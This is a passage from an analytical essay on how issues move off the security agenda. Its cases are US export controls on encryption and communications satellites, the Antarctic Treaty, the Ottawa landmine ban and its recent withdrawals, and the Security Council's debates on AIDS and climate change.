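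The companies' case was hard to answer because foreign firms also sold strong encryption. Each such sale took a customer from an American firm, and the NSA still couldn't read the messages. In the January 2000 rule, the Commerce Department promised to protect American exporters if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members, and the October rule did much of that. Published code weakened the controls further. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned PGP's source code from printed books, which Americans could legally send abroad, and rebuilt the program.

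The courts' influence is harder to judge. Officials changed the rules shortly before one important ruling and again before a rehearing, which suggests that they wanted to avoid a lasting defeat. But Bernstein's case concerned source code, and the companies mostly wanted to sell finished products, which a final victory for him would not necessarily have freed from controls. The litigation probably explains the 2000 rule's generous treatment of open source code better than it explains the rest of the rule.

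Many of the formal controls survived in a milder form. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. The Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) still described a licence requirement for every country except Canada, although broad exceptions covered most sales. Commerce cut the reporting duties again in 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Eliminate Reporting Requirements for Certain Encryption Items*.

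The NSA also had other ways to read messages. In 2013 newspapers reported, from Edward Snowden's documents, that it was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. One suspected result was a random number generator in a federal standard, whose output its designer could have predicted. NIST told people to stop using it. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of code machines, in 1970. The CIA kept its share until 2018 and read the messages of many governments that bought the machines. Security officials may have accepted the loss of open controls more easily because they had these covert ones, hidden from exporters and most legislators.

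The old rules also left many websites open to attack. In 2015 researchers found that these sites still accepted the weak keys American companies had once built in for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### Satellites leave and return

Commercial satellites left the Munitions List faster, with strong support from the companies that made them. In 1988 President Reagan decided to let China launch American satellites because demand for launches was outgrowing what American rockets could supply. In November 1990 President Bush ordered officials to take dual-use goods off the Munitions List unless that would endanger significant security interests. Two years later the State Department handed the Commerce Department control of communications satellites that had none of nine militarily sensitive features, such as those that could help armed forces in battle. When Washington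 imposed missile sanctions on China in 1993, they blocked exports of the satellites still under State but not those under Commerce.

Manufacturers wanted the remaining satellites moved to Commerce too. Officials from State, Defense, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere studied the question in 1995, and the secretary of state then refused to give up the more sensitive satellites. Commerce appealed to President Clinton, who overruled State in March 1996, and the new rules appeared that autumn. To reassure State and Defense, Commerce agreed to control exports of sensitive satellites to every destination and to let the five reviewing agencies decide disputed licences by majority vote.

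By then the events that would reverse the move had already happened. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral exploded, a year after another had destroyed one built by Hughes. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause of the 1996 failure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, Loral led a review by several satellite companies and gave China their report before consulting the State Department. Loral said the Chinese had already found the fault, a bad solder joint, and that it had passed on no significant technology. But the fault was in the rocket's guidance system, and China's satellite rockets were closely related to its long-range missiles. After October 1996 China reported 27 successful launches in a row through 2002, which made some people wonder how much the Americans had helped.

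The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Clinton had approved another Loral launch in February, reportedly over the department's strong opposition. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. That autumn, before a House committee under Christopher Cox had finished investigating technology transfers to China, Congress ordered all commercial communications satellites back to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. Loral, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, later agreed to pay civil penalties totalling $52 million.

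Congress had some reason to distrust Commerce, but the transfer completed in 1996 could not have caused earlier breaches. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that eight of 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine had Commerce licences that lacked the full set of conditions for protecting technology. It also reported possible violations in 14 campaigns, at least six of which must have had all the conditions, so stricter licences would not have prevented every problem.

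After 1999 American companies needed State's approval for many technical discussions with foreign customers and insurers, including those in allied countries. Industry groups estimated that the US share of the market fell from about three-quarters in the mid-1990s to about a quarter a decade later. How much of that fall was due to the change of list is disputed. The market slumped after 2000 when the telecommunications boom ended, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. There were also perhaps twenty large orders in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift the percentages a long way. But the rules clearly gave European companies a selling point. Although the rules were meant to keep technology from China, they encouraged foreign firms to do business there without American companies. Alcatel and its successor built satellites without controlled American parts, partly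 so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets.

In April 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. The defence act for 2013 then gave the president the power to move them, but banned exports of the released satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism (FAA, *Space Export Controls Update*, 2014). Most of the changes took effect in November 2014. Satellites with certain military or intelligence capabilities remained on the Munitions List.

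### Conditions for getting out and staying out

The answers to the four questions changed at each step, though seldom all at once.

| Period | Who decides? | What may be published? | Which law applies? | Who is being protected from whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption before the 1996 move | State, with advice from the NSA | Most papers in practice; software that foreigners can get needs a licence | Arms export law | The country from foreign governments and terrorists who hide their messages |
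| Encryption, 1996–2000 | Commerce, with security agencies and the Justice Department voting | Printed code, but not the same code online | Commerce rules under emergency powers | The country from the same enemies, and the public from criminals |
| Encryption since 2000 | Companies for most sales, after any required review | Nearly everything, with notice to the government for some code | Commerce rules with broad exceptions | Users from thieves and spies, and the country from hostile governments |
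| Satellites before the 1996 move | State and Defense; Commerce for less sensitive models from 1992 | Sensitive technical data only under licence | Arms export law for the sensitive models | The country from rivals' missile programmes |
| Satellites, 1996–1999 | Commerce, with a majority vote in disputes | Much the same | Commerce rules; State keeps much of the technology | The country from rivals, and its industry from foreign competitors |
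| Satellites, 1999–2014 | State and Defense | Less, because talks with allies often need approval too | Arms export law, by order of Congress | The country from China above all |
| Satellites since 2014 | Commerce for most models | More, especially to allies | Commerce rules, with a statutory ban on China | The country from China and a few other states |

Encryption moved to the Commerce list 19 years after the first clash with academics in 1977, and reached general release after 23 years. The transfer of satellites was completed in 1996, six years after Bush's order. Congress reversed the transfer about six months after the first newspaper report, and satellites were not released again until more than 15 years after their return to the munitions list.

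After every exit, the security agencies kept the controls they wanted most, which covered military versions and most encryption sales to foreign governments or satellite sales to China. In each case, an industry was losing business to foreign competitors, and the Commerce Department already had a licensing system that could take over. Without that system, officials would have had to either treat the product as a weapon or not control it at all.

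Satellites returned to the Munitions List because a suspected leak to a rival gave Congress a specific reason to distrust the new arrangement, and because the rules were easy to reimpose on a few manufacturers. The attacks of September 2001 were a much larger shock, but they did not return encryption to the list. Two days after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then encryption was in every web browser, and a new law could not have recalled the free code already on computers around the world. In 2018 Congress passed the kind of export statute that Clinton had said would be an occasion to reconsider encryption's move to Commerce, but encryption stayed there.

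The two satellite releases also differed in who had agreed to them. In 1996 the president overruled the State Department, so when the scandal broke, critics of the move could say they had warned against it. The second release started with a report from the Defense and State departments and passed through Congress. It took far longer, but Congress has not reversed it.

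## Leaving by treaty: Antarctica and landmines

Congress could put satellites back on the Munitions List by itself because only the American government had taken them off. A treaty takes longer to reach, but it should be harder to undo, since a government that leaves has to justify its decision to all the other members. In 1959 twelve governments agreed to keep military competition out of Antarctica, and none of them has left. In 1997 a much larger group agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Five countries have left that treaty since December 2025, and all five border Russia.

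### Huts, flags and warships

By the 1940s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and kept open the option of making their own.

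The disputes were petty but occasionally armed. *Averting the Battle for Antarctica* describes countries tearing down each other's flags, destroying each other's stations and sending rival expeditions to the same places. In February 1952 Argentine sailors at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. A year later British marines pulled down an Argentine hut and a Chilean one on Deception Island and deported two Argentines. Britain took both countries to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but neither accepted the court's authority.

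The United States and the Soviet Union were also watching each other. In the southern summer of 1946–47, the US Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men to Antarctica, partly to practise operating in polar conditions. In 1948 the United States proposed governing the continent jointly with the seven claimants, which would have excluded the Soviet Union. Most of the claimants did not want to share their sovereignty, and in 1950 the Soviet Union announced that it would not recognise any settlement reached without it.

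Scientists then created a temporary arrangement that the diplomats could copy. During the International Geophysical Year (July 1957 to December 1958), twelve countries did research in Antarctica. Their governments informally agreed that nothing the scientists did would count for or against any country's territorial claim. The Soviet Union put stations in the sector that Australia claimed, and the United States put one at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet.

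Kokyay (2022) credits the Geophysical Year with calming the rivalry somewhat. But it also made a settlement more urgent, because the Soviet scientists intended to stay after it ended and nobody could make them leave. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. The talks took 18 months. According to Kokyay, the Americans, the Soviets and the British each tried to deny their opponents an advantage without adding to Cold War tension.

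### The treaty of 1959

The twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. According to its preamble, it is "in the interest of all mankind" that the continent stay peaceful forever (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961). The rest of the treaty is more practical and deals with what each rival feared from the others.

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It still lets armed forces supply people and equipment for research. This mattered because navies and air forces had most of the ships and aircraft that could get there. A separate article, which Argentina and other southern countries particularly wanted, bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

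Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens a claim, so countries no longer have a legal reason to build huts on disputed land. They also may not make new claims or enlarge old ones. *Averting the Battle for Antarctica* traces the idea behind Article IV to a Chilean proposal and describes it as the step that made the treaty possible.

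Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each member with a vote appoint its own observers, who can enter any station at any time without an invitation, examine ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and take photographs from the air. Members inspect each other directly, not through an international agency. New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, and American observers visited Soviet stations soon afterwards. Members must also make their scientific results freely available (Arctic Portal, *International Agreements*).

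### Why rivals signed it and stayed

Antarctica had little military value in 1959. Sea ice closed off most of the coast for much of the year, every likely target was thousands of kilometres away, and both superpowers were building missiles that could reach each other from home. Neither army had to give up anything it was using. Each superpower mainly wanted to keep the other from establishing bases there, and a ban could do that for both.

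Among the claimants, Australia accepted the treaty because it could not evict the Soviet stations, and Britain because it did not want to keep sending warships to protect a few huts. Both kept their legal position without having to pay for its defence. The Soviet Union got a vote and the right to work anywhere on the continent. Transparency hardly conflicted with security because the stations held so few secrets.

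A comparison with the Arctic suggests that Antarctica's low military value mattered a lot. The Arctic lies on the shortest route between Russia and North America, and Russia bases much of its nuclear submarine fleet there. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a plan in Murmansk to return the Arctic's non-military business to ordinary politics, which Hansen gives as an example of rearticulation. The Arctic countries later set up a council that deliberately avoided military matters. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members suspended their work in the council. The Antarctic Treaty's annual meeting still went ahead that year, although Russia and Ukraine are both members.

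The Antarctic Treaty held even when two of its signatories, Argentina and Britain, fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Neither carried the fighting into the treaty area, which starts at 60 degrees south, and that June diplomats from both countries attended talks in New Zealand about Antarctic minerals. Those talks led to a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the treaty's members banned mining instead. No one had yet found a deposit worth exploiting, so no company had an Antarctic mining business to defend.

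The Antarctic Treaty is also unusually difficult to leave because it has no ordinary withdrawal clause. Since 1991, any voting member has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, but none has. If a conference approved an amendment that did not take effect within two years, a member could then give notice of withdrawal, but it would remain bound for another two years. A country that left would gain little, since the other members would keep their stations and claims, and it would have restarted the contest that the treaty suspended.

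Some observers doubt that this will last. Americas Quarterly points to President Trump's claims on Greenland, Russian aggression, a more assertive China and the warming of the continent. Lowy Institute's *Is the security narrative itself a threat to Antarctic stability* argues that suspicion alone could make Antarctica less stable. Once officials read ordinary research as a sign of strategic intent, openness begins to look risky and restraint looks weak. The suspicion has some basis, because a dish that receives data from a weather satellite can also serve an army, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether it does. But if governments respond by restricting inspections, they will know even less about what the dishes are for.

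### How campaigners changed the question about landmines

Campaigners against landmines had a harder task than the Antarctic negotiators because mines were already in common use. Armies valued them because they were cheap and could guard a border or slow an attack with few soldiers. As long as the question was whether mines helped an army, officers were the natural people to answer it.

The people who reframed the landmine debate were mostly surgeons, aid workers and mine clearers who had worked in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan. They described what mines did to farmers and children years after the fighting stopped. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), with the American activist Jody Williams as coordinator.

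*Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, analyses how the campaign taught governments to see their interests differently. The campaign spread information about injuries, built support inside and outside governments, and linked mines to the older principle that weapons must not strike soldiers and civilians alike. It also demanded that governments justify mines in public, so officials had to explain why an army needed them, whereas previously critics had to prove that it could do without them.

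Campaigners also challenged the military case for landmines. A 1996 Red Cross study of mine use in 26 conflicts found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided any of them. Retired American generals, including the commander of the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. Garcia, who studies humanitarian arms agreements, argues that moral stigma changed the national security calculation that had favoured keeping such weapons. The stigma was probably easier to accept because respected soldiers had said that giving up the mines would do little military harm.

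Official talks on landmines produced only modest new limits in May 1996. They were held in the UN forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that in October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments and 24 observers in Ottawa and closed the meeting by inviting them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. The negotiators met outside the UN forum, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide.

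The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years and a freer right to withdraw in wartime. The other countries refused, and Clinton did not sign. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It took effect on 1 March 1999. Florini wrote at the time that citizens' groups had never before organised an international security treaty over the objections of the major military powers. The landmine campaign had uncertainty about policy, an issue that people could be brought to see differently, money, and partners in government, all of which Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists among the things such campaigns need.

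### What the ban achieved

The convention now has 162 members, and 94 countries have destroyed all their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in total. Global Rift reports that 99 countries had mined land in 1999, compared with 57 in 2024. China, Russia and the United States never joined, but for years even the main holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines.

Casualties, however, have risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. The annual total had fallen below 4,000 in 2013. Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members of the convention, so the increase reflects the convention's limited reach more than violations by members.

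No inspectors check whether treaty members comply. Governments file annual reports, and researchers working for the ICBL compare them with what they can find out. *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) names Greece and Ukraine as still holding stocks that they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010, respectively. The campaign can embarrass governments this way, but it cannot search army depots. Inspectors would not necessarily do much better, because the mines are small enough to hold in one hand.

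### The five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they wanted to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They said in a joint statement (300Polityka, 2025) that the security situation in the region had "significantly deteriorated" since their countries ratified the treaty, and that they had to consider every measure that might strengthen deterrence and defence. Finland followed in April. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

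| Country | Became a member | Gave formal notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five had joined before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and some of their politicians had never accepted the ban. Calibre Defence quotes Jussi Niinistö, later Finland's defence minister, who wrote in 2014 that joining had been "a strategic mistake devoid of military and economic justifications". Opponents of the ban therefore already had their arguments when the war in Ukraine grew, much as critics of the first satellite transfer did when that scandal broke.

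Finland's government based its argument for leaving on how Russia was fighting. Delval and Rogers (2026) point out in *Legality and Reality* that the convention never covered anti-vehicle mines, so Finland could already lay mines against tanks. Leaving allowed it to use mines against soldiers on foot as well, and in December 2024 the defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, cited Russia's repeated infantry assaults as a reason to reconsider mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), found several causes for the reversal, including political changes in Washington and Helsinki and Finland's demographic and economic conditions, but gave most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics.

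Opponents of the withdrawals still dispute the military case. Critics quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) said the mines had "limited military utility but devastating humanitarian consequences". The claim of limited military utility is harder to defend after dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. But those minefields combined several kinds of mine with artillery and drones, so it is hard to tell how much the anti-personnel mines contributed.

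The convention's withdrawal clause may have encouraged the five to act early. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to prevent governments from dropping the ban just when they would be tempted to use mines. A country that fears invasion therefore has to leave while still at peace. Ukraine had missed that chance, so in 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful and reports growing signs that Ukraine uses the mines.

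Rebuilding a stock of mines is slow. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, keeping some for training. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the country moved to restart domestic production in October 2026. It plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. Its first new mines will therefore come at least two years after it left the treaty. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania also planned to make mines, in cooperation with Finland.

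FOI expects Finland's mine purchases to cause problems for joint defence with Sweden, which interprets the ban strictly and may not be able to help Finnish units with operations that involve mines. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) reports that campaigners have written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) connects the reversal with Finland's diplomacy on AI. Finland has just left an arms treaty because Russia never joined, so it will have some difficulty persuading other governments to accept limits that their rivals might refuse.

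### Does an exit hold when the threat returns?

Most countries where the old threat came back have left the landmine ban. Of the six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia, only Norway is still a party to the ban. Norway's foreign minister argued in 2025 that weakening it would make it easier for armed groups elsewhere to use mines. Norway gave up less by staying than Finland would have, because its border with Russia is short and in the far north, but its decision shows that a returning threat does not automatically make a country leave.

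No country outside the region has followed the five in leaving the landmine ban, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since early 2025. More countries could leave if their governments conclude that they need to keep to a humanitarian treaty only while they feel safe.

| | Antarctica | Landmines |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for every signatory | Low for most members; higher for those facing a large army across a land border |
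| Verification | Any voting member can inspect any station | Governments' own reports and research by campaigners |
| Great-power consent | The United States and the Soviet Union signed; China joined in 1983 | China, Russia and the United States stayed out |
| Withdrawal | Only after a review conference and a failed amendment | Six months' notice, but not effective during a war |
| Hansen's form | Stabilization | Rearticulation for most members, stabilization for Russia's neighbours |

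Great-power consent seems to explain more of the difference between the two treaties than verification does. Unrestricted inspection reassured the Antarctic rivals, but Finland left the Ottawa Convention because Russia was outside it and could use mines openly, not because Finland suspected another member of cheating. Consent is not enough by itself, however. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its programme.

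The stricter withdrawal terms probably matter less than they appear. Ukraine was legally unable to leave the landmine ban and set it aside anyway. Finland might have done the same if it had been bound as tightly as the members of the Antarctic Treaty. Strict terms can delay a government that is merely tempted to leave, but they are unlikely to stop one that thinks its survival is at stake.

Military value is the least stable of the four conditions because it depends on what armies believe at the time. Officers who thought in 1997 that they could do without landmines were judging from the wars they knew. An Antarctic station could also become more useful to an army if satellites need more receivers near the pole.

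In Hansen's terms, Antarctica is a clear case of stabilization, because the territorial dispute persisted. To support its claim, Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where British and Argentine parties had clashed in 1952. In January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent.

The landmine case fits rearticulation in countries where the mines themselves were the main danger. In Mozambique, which announced in 2015 that it had cleared its known minefields, the convention dealt with the harm that had prompted the ban. Finland, however, had used mines as a defence against Russia's much larger army, and the convention did nothing to reduce that threat. Hansen asks whether an apparent settlement has addressed the grievances behind the conflict. For Russia's neighbours the convention had not, and they had given up one of their defences against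 a danger that remained.

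## Leaving by loss of attention: AIDS and climate change

AIDS left the international security agenda without a new law or treaty. Diplomats and health officials had put it there in 2000, largely to get money and attention, and over the next decade most of them went back to talking about it as a disease. People worried about climate change tried the same approach from 2007, with less success. Like some AI safety advocates, they cared about the problem itself and hoped that security language would persuade governments that had ignored other arguments.

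### The Security Council takes up a disease

On 10 January 2000, with US Vice President Al Gore in the chair, the UN Security Council debated AIDS, the first health issue it had discussed as a threat to peace and security. The debate lasted over seven hours and had more than 40 speakers, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000). Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa the year before as armed conflict had. Zambia's representative called AIDS "a threat to our very survival as viable nations", which is almost exactly the kind of claim the Copenhagen School describes.

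The officials in charge of the response wanted money more than emergency powers. Mark Malloch Brown, head of the UN Development Programme, pointed out that the United States spent $10 billion a year on an epidemic with 40,000 new cases, while official spending in Africa, which had 4 million new cases, was about $165 million. Peter Piot, who ran the UN's joint AIDS programme, UNAIDS, asked for $1–3 billion a year and remarked that governments had just found hundreds of billions for the Y2K computer bug.

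Not everyone accepted AIDS as a security issue. Namibia's health minister said that AIDS was outside the Security Council's responsibilities, but that the Council could help by ending wars that took money from clinics. That spring the Clinton administration classed AIDS as a threat to American national security, but Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he did not see it as one.

A United Nations (2000) record of a February meeting shows that the American delegation hoped for a Security Council resolution before the international AIDS conference in Durban that July. The Council adopted one unanimously on 17 July, three days after the conference closed. The strongest sentence in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308* (2000) is the preamble's warning that AIDS, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". In the operative part, the Council encouraged governments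 to offer peacekeepers voluntary and confidential testing, counselling and treatment, and asked the secretary-general for more training. The resolution placed no obligations on anyone, although the Council has the power to impose sanctions and authorise wars.

### Armies that did not collapse

The case for treating AIDS as a security threat was a chain of plausible steps. Soldiers are young, often away from home and paid in cash, so many experts assumed that they had far higher rates of HIV than civilians. Losing officers, teachers, judges and police to AIDS would leave armies less able to fight and states less able to govern. Orphans would grow up to join militias, and the resulting wars would spread the virus further. The Cairo Review's *Governing a World with HIV and Aids* traces a wave of publications making this argument to a US intelligence report of January 2000, and finds that they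 relied mostly on anecdotes and offered little evidence.

By 2006 researchers had started to check the steps in the argument that AIDS threatened security. Barnett and Prins (2006), in *HIV/AIDS and security*, a report for UNAIDS, set out to separate fact from fiction in claims that many people thought well established. McInnes (2006), in *HIV/aids and security*, examined the Security Council's claims and found the causal links weaker than the Council had suggested. Whiteside, de Waal and Gebre-Tensae (2006) concluded that HIV levels in armies varied with the soldiers' ages, their deployments and the stage of the local epidemic. They thought armies in general were well placed to withstand the disease, found little evidence that war spread it, and called the wider threat to international security speculative.

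The largest review, *HIV/AIDS, Security and Conflict*, came out ten years after the Council's debate. De Waal, Klot and colleagues drew on 29 commissioned studies and reported that several of the more alarmist links between AIDS and state security had not held up. The evidence did support some narrower concerns. AIDS could damage a unit's cohesion, discipline and fighting ability, and police forces had received little help with prevention. For soldiers, de Waal and colleagues recommended making commanders responsible for prevention, because orders and discipline were likely to work better than education alone. Military methods therefore had some use against AIDS within the armed forces, but this is a much smaller claim than the one governments heard in 2000.

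The predictions may have failed partly because the alarm led to action, as defenders of the Y2K effort say about the computer failures that never came. Treatment prevented a great many deaths, but it arrived too late to explain everything. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking antiretroviral drugs, and the epidemic had been severe in several countries for a decade. Botswana, where around a quarter of adults had HIV, remained one of the most stable states on the continent.

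### Where the money came from

UNAIDS estimates that funding for AIDS programmes in poorer countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to nearly $16 billion in 2009. The largest single addition was the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush proposed in January 2003 with $15 billion over five years. Congress authorised PEPFAR that May and voted money for it each year. Despite its name, the programme did not rely on emergency powers. A coordinator in the State Department ran it with help from health and aid agencies.

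It is hard to say how much of this money the security argument brought in. *The national security implications of HIV/AIDS* (Feldbaum, Lee and Patel, 2006) describes how the heads of UNAIDS and the new Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria used the argument to appeal to states' strategic interests. Congress also called AIDS a serious security issue in the PEPFAR law. But Bush presented the plan as "a work of mercy", and evangelical Christians lobbied for it. Senator Jesse Helms, long one of the fiercest opponents of foreign aid and AIDS spending, had changed his mind in 2002 for religious reasons. Generic manufacturers had also cut the price of a year's treatment from more than $10,000 to a few hundred dollars, so donors could finally afford treatment that worked.

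Funding kept growing after 2006, while scholars were discrediting the security case. If legislators had been paying mainly to save African armies, some of them would probably have lost interest. The security argument probably helped bring AIDS to the attention of presidents and foreign ministers who did not normally deal with disease, and other arguments then sustained the funding.

### Elbe's dilemma

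Stefan Elbe, a political scientist, asked in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006) whether the benefits of treating AIDS as a security issue were worth the dangers. He accepted that security language could raise awareness and bring in resources, but argued that it moved the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. He argued that it also made help depend on donors' national interests instead of altruism, and let governments reserve treatment for soldiers and elites on the grounds that they keep the state secure. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat, in his view, also worked against years of effort to get people to see HIV as a normal illness. Elbe did not think securitization theory could settle the question, but he hoped that advocates who knew the risks would choose their words more carefully.

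His worries were reasonable, but the harshest treatment of people with HIV mostly came before anyone called AIDS a security issue. Cuba confined them to sanatoriums from 1986 until the early 1990s, and the United States banned foreigners with HIV from entering between 1987 and 2010. Both governments acted in the name of public health, so keeping an issue in a health ministry does not guarantee mild treatment. Some armies did refuse recruits with HIV, and in 2008 a South African court struck down that country's policy.

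Elbe's fears did not come true on a large scale, partly because the security framing of AIDS remained limited. Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton concluded in *HIV, AIDS and security* (2010) that AIDS was "only partially securitized at best", and that people had overestimated both the political consensus and the evidence. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* examined four of the main global statements on the disease and found that they presented it as a matter of development and human rights as well as security. Vieira's *The Securitization of the HIV/AIDS Epidemic as a Norm* attributes more influence to the security idea, describing it as an international norm that spread between governments. Both accounts could be right, since a phrase can spread among governments without changing what they do.

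No official announced that AIDS had stopped being a security issue. The Security Council has not repealed Resolution 1308, and in 2011 it adopted a second resolution on AIDS, again mostly about peacekeepers and sexual violence in war. But when governments agreed the UN's development goals in 2015, they put ending the epidemic under health, and by then the diplomats who worried about disease were talking about Ebola. In *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013), McInnes and Rushton argue that evidence contributed to the shift. Advocates had based the security argument on factual claims that others could check, and the argument weakened when the evidence did not support them. Others could not have checked those claims if the infection rates and the studies had been classified.

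### Climate change at the Security Council

Britain called the Security Council's first debate on climate change for 17 April 2007. *Energy, Security and Climate*, a briefing from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council, noted that the proposal, like the one for the AIDS debate, raised the question of whether the subject belonged there. The foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said that climate change was about "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world", and not about narrow national security. She was presenting a humanity framing to a body that governments had designed to deal with wars.

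The United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007) reports that more than 50 delegations spoke. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said that climate change threatened them no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations. China answered that the Council had no professional competence in the subject. Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. The objectors mostly agreed that climate change was serious, but they did not want 15 governments, five of them with a veto, to decide what to do about it.

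In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risk a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve Security Council members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* gives their reasons. India argued that rich countries were trying to avoid their promises on climate finance by moving the subject to a body that does not work by consensus. China's ambassador warned against the "securitization of climate issues", using the scholars' own term. Kenya voted in favour but had declined to co-sponsor the text because it lacked broad agreement.

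The objectors were resisting quite a small step. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) calls the draft "relatively modest", since it mainly asked for better analysis, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, thought its main purpose was symbolic. The draft would have given the secretary-general two years to write a report, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). Nobody proposed sanctions on heavy polluters, and the largest polluters could have vetoed them.

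### In and out of American strategy

In the United States, climate change has entered or left the official security strategy with each change of party. President Obama's 2015 strategy called it an "urgent and growing threat to our national security". The encyclopedia article *National Security Strategy (United States)* traces this idea to Pentagon studies from the 1990s. President Trump removed climate change from the strategy in December 2017, six days after he signed a defence act in which Congress called it a direct threat to national security and told the Pentagon to list its most vulnerable bases. President Biden put it back in 2022, calling it the greatest of the world's shared problems and "potentially existential", as quoted in The Washington Times' *All about Trump's revised National Security Strategy* (2025).

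Trump's second-term national security strategy, published in late 2025, went further than removing climate change. Waldman (2025), in *White House says the real threat is climate policy*, reports that the White House rejected "disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies" and said they threaten the United States. McDonnell (2025), in *Trump elevates fossil fuels in national security plan*, reports that the strategy also made oil and gas production a cornerstone of national security.

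National security strategies are weak evidence of what a government does. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) describes them as public messaging and instructions to officials, and says they do not constrain the president. Biden's most important climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, consisted largely of tax credits that Congress passed by ordinary procedure. Biden also used some exceptional powers that June. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to boost production of solar panels and heat pumps, and declared an emergency over electricity supply so that he could suspend tariffs on imported panels. But he refused to declare the general climate emergency that activists wanted, and these measures were small compared with the tax credits.

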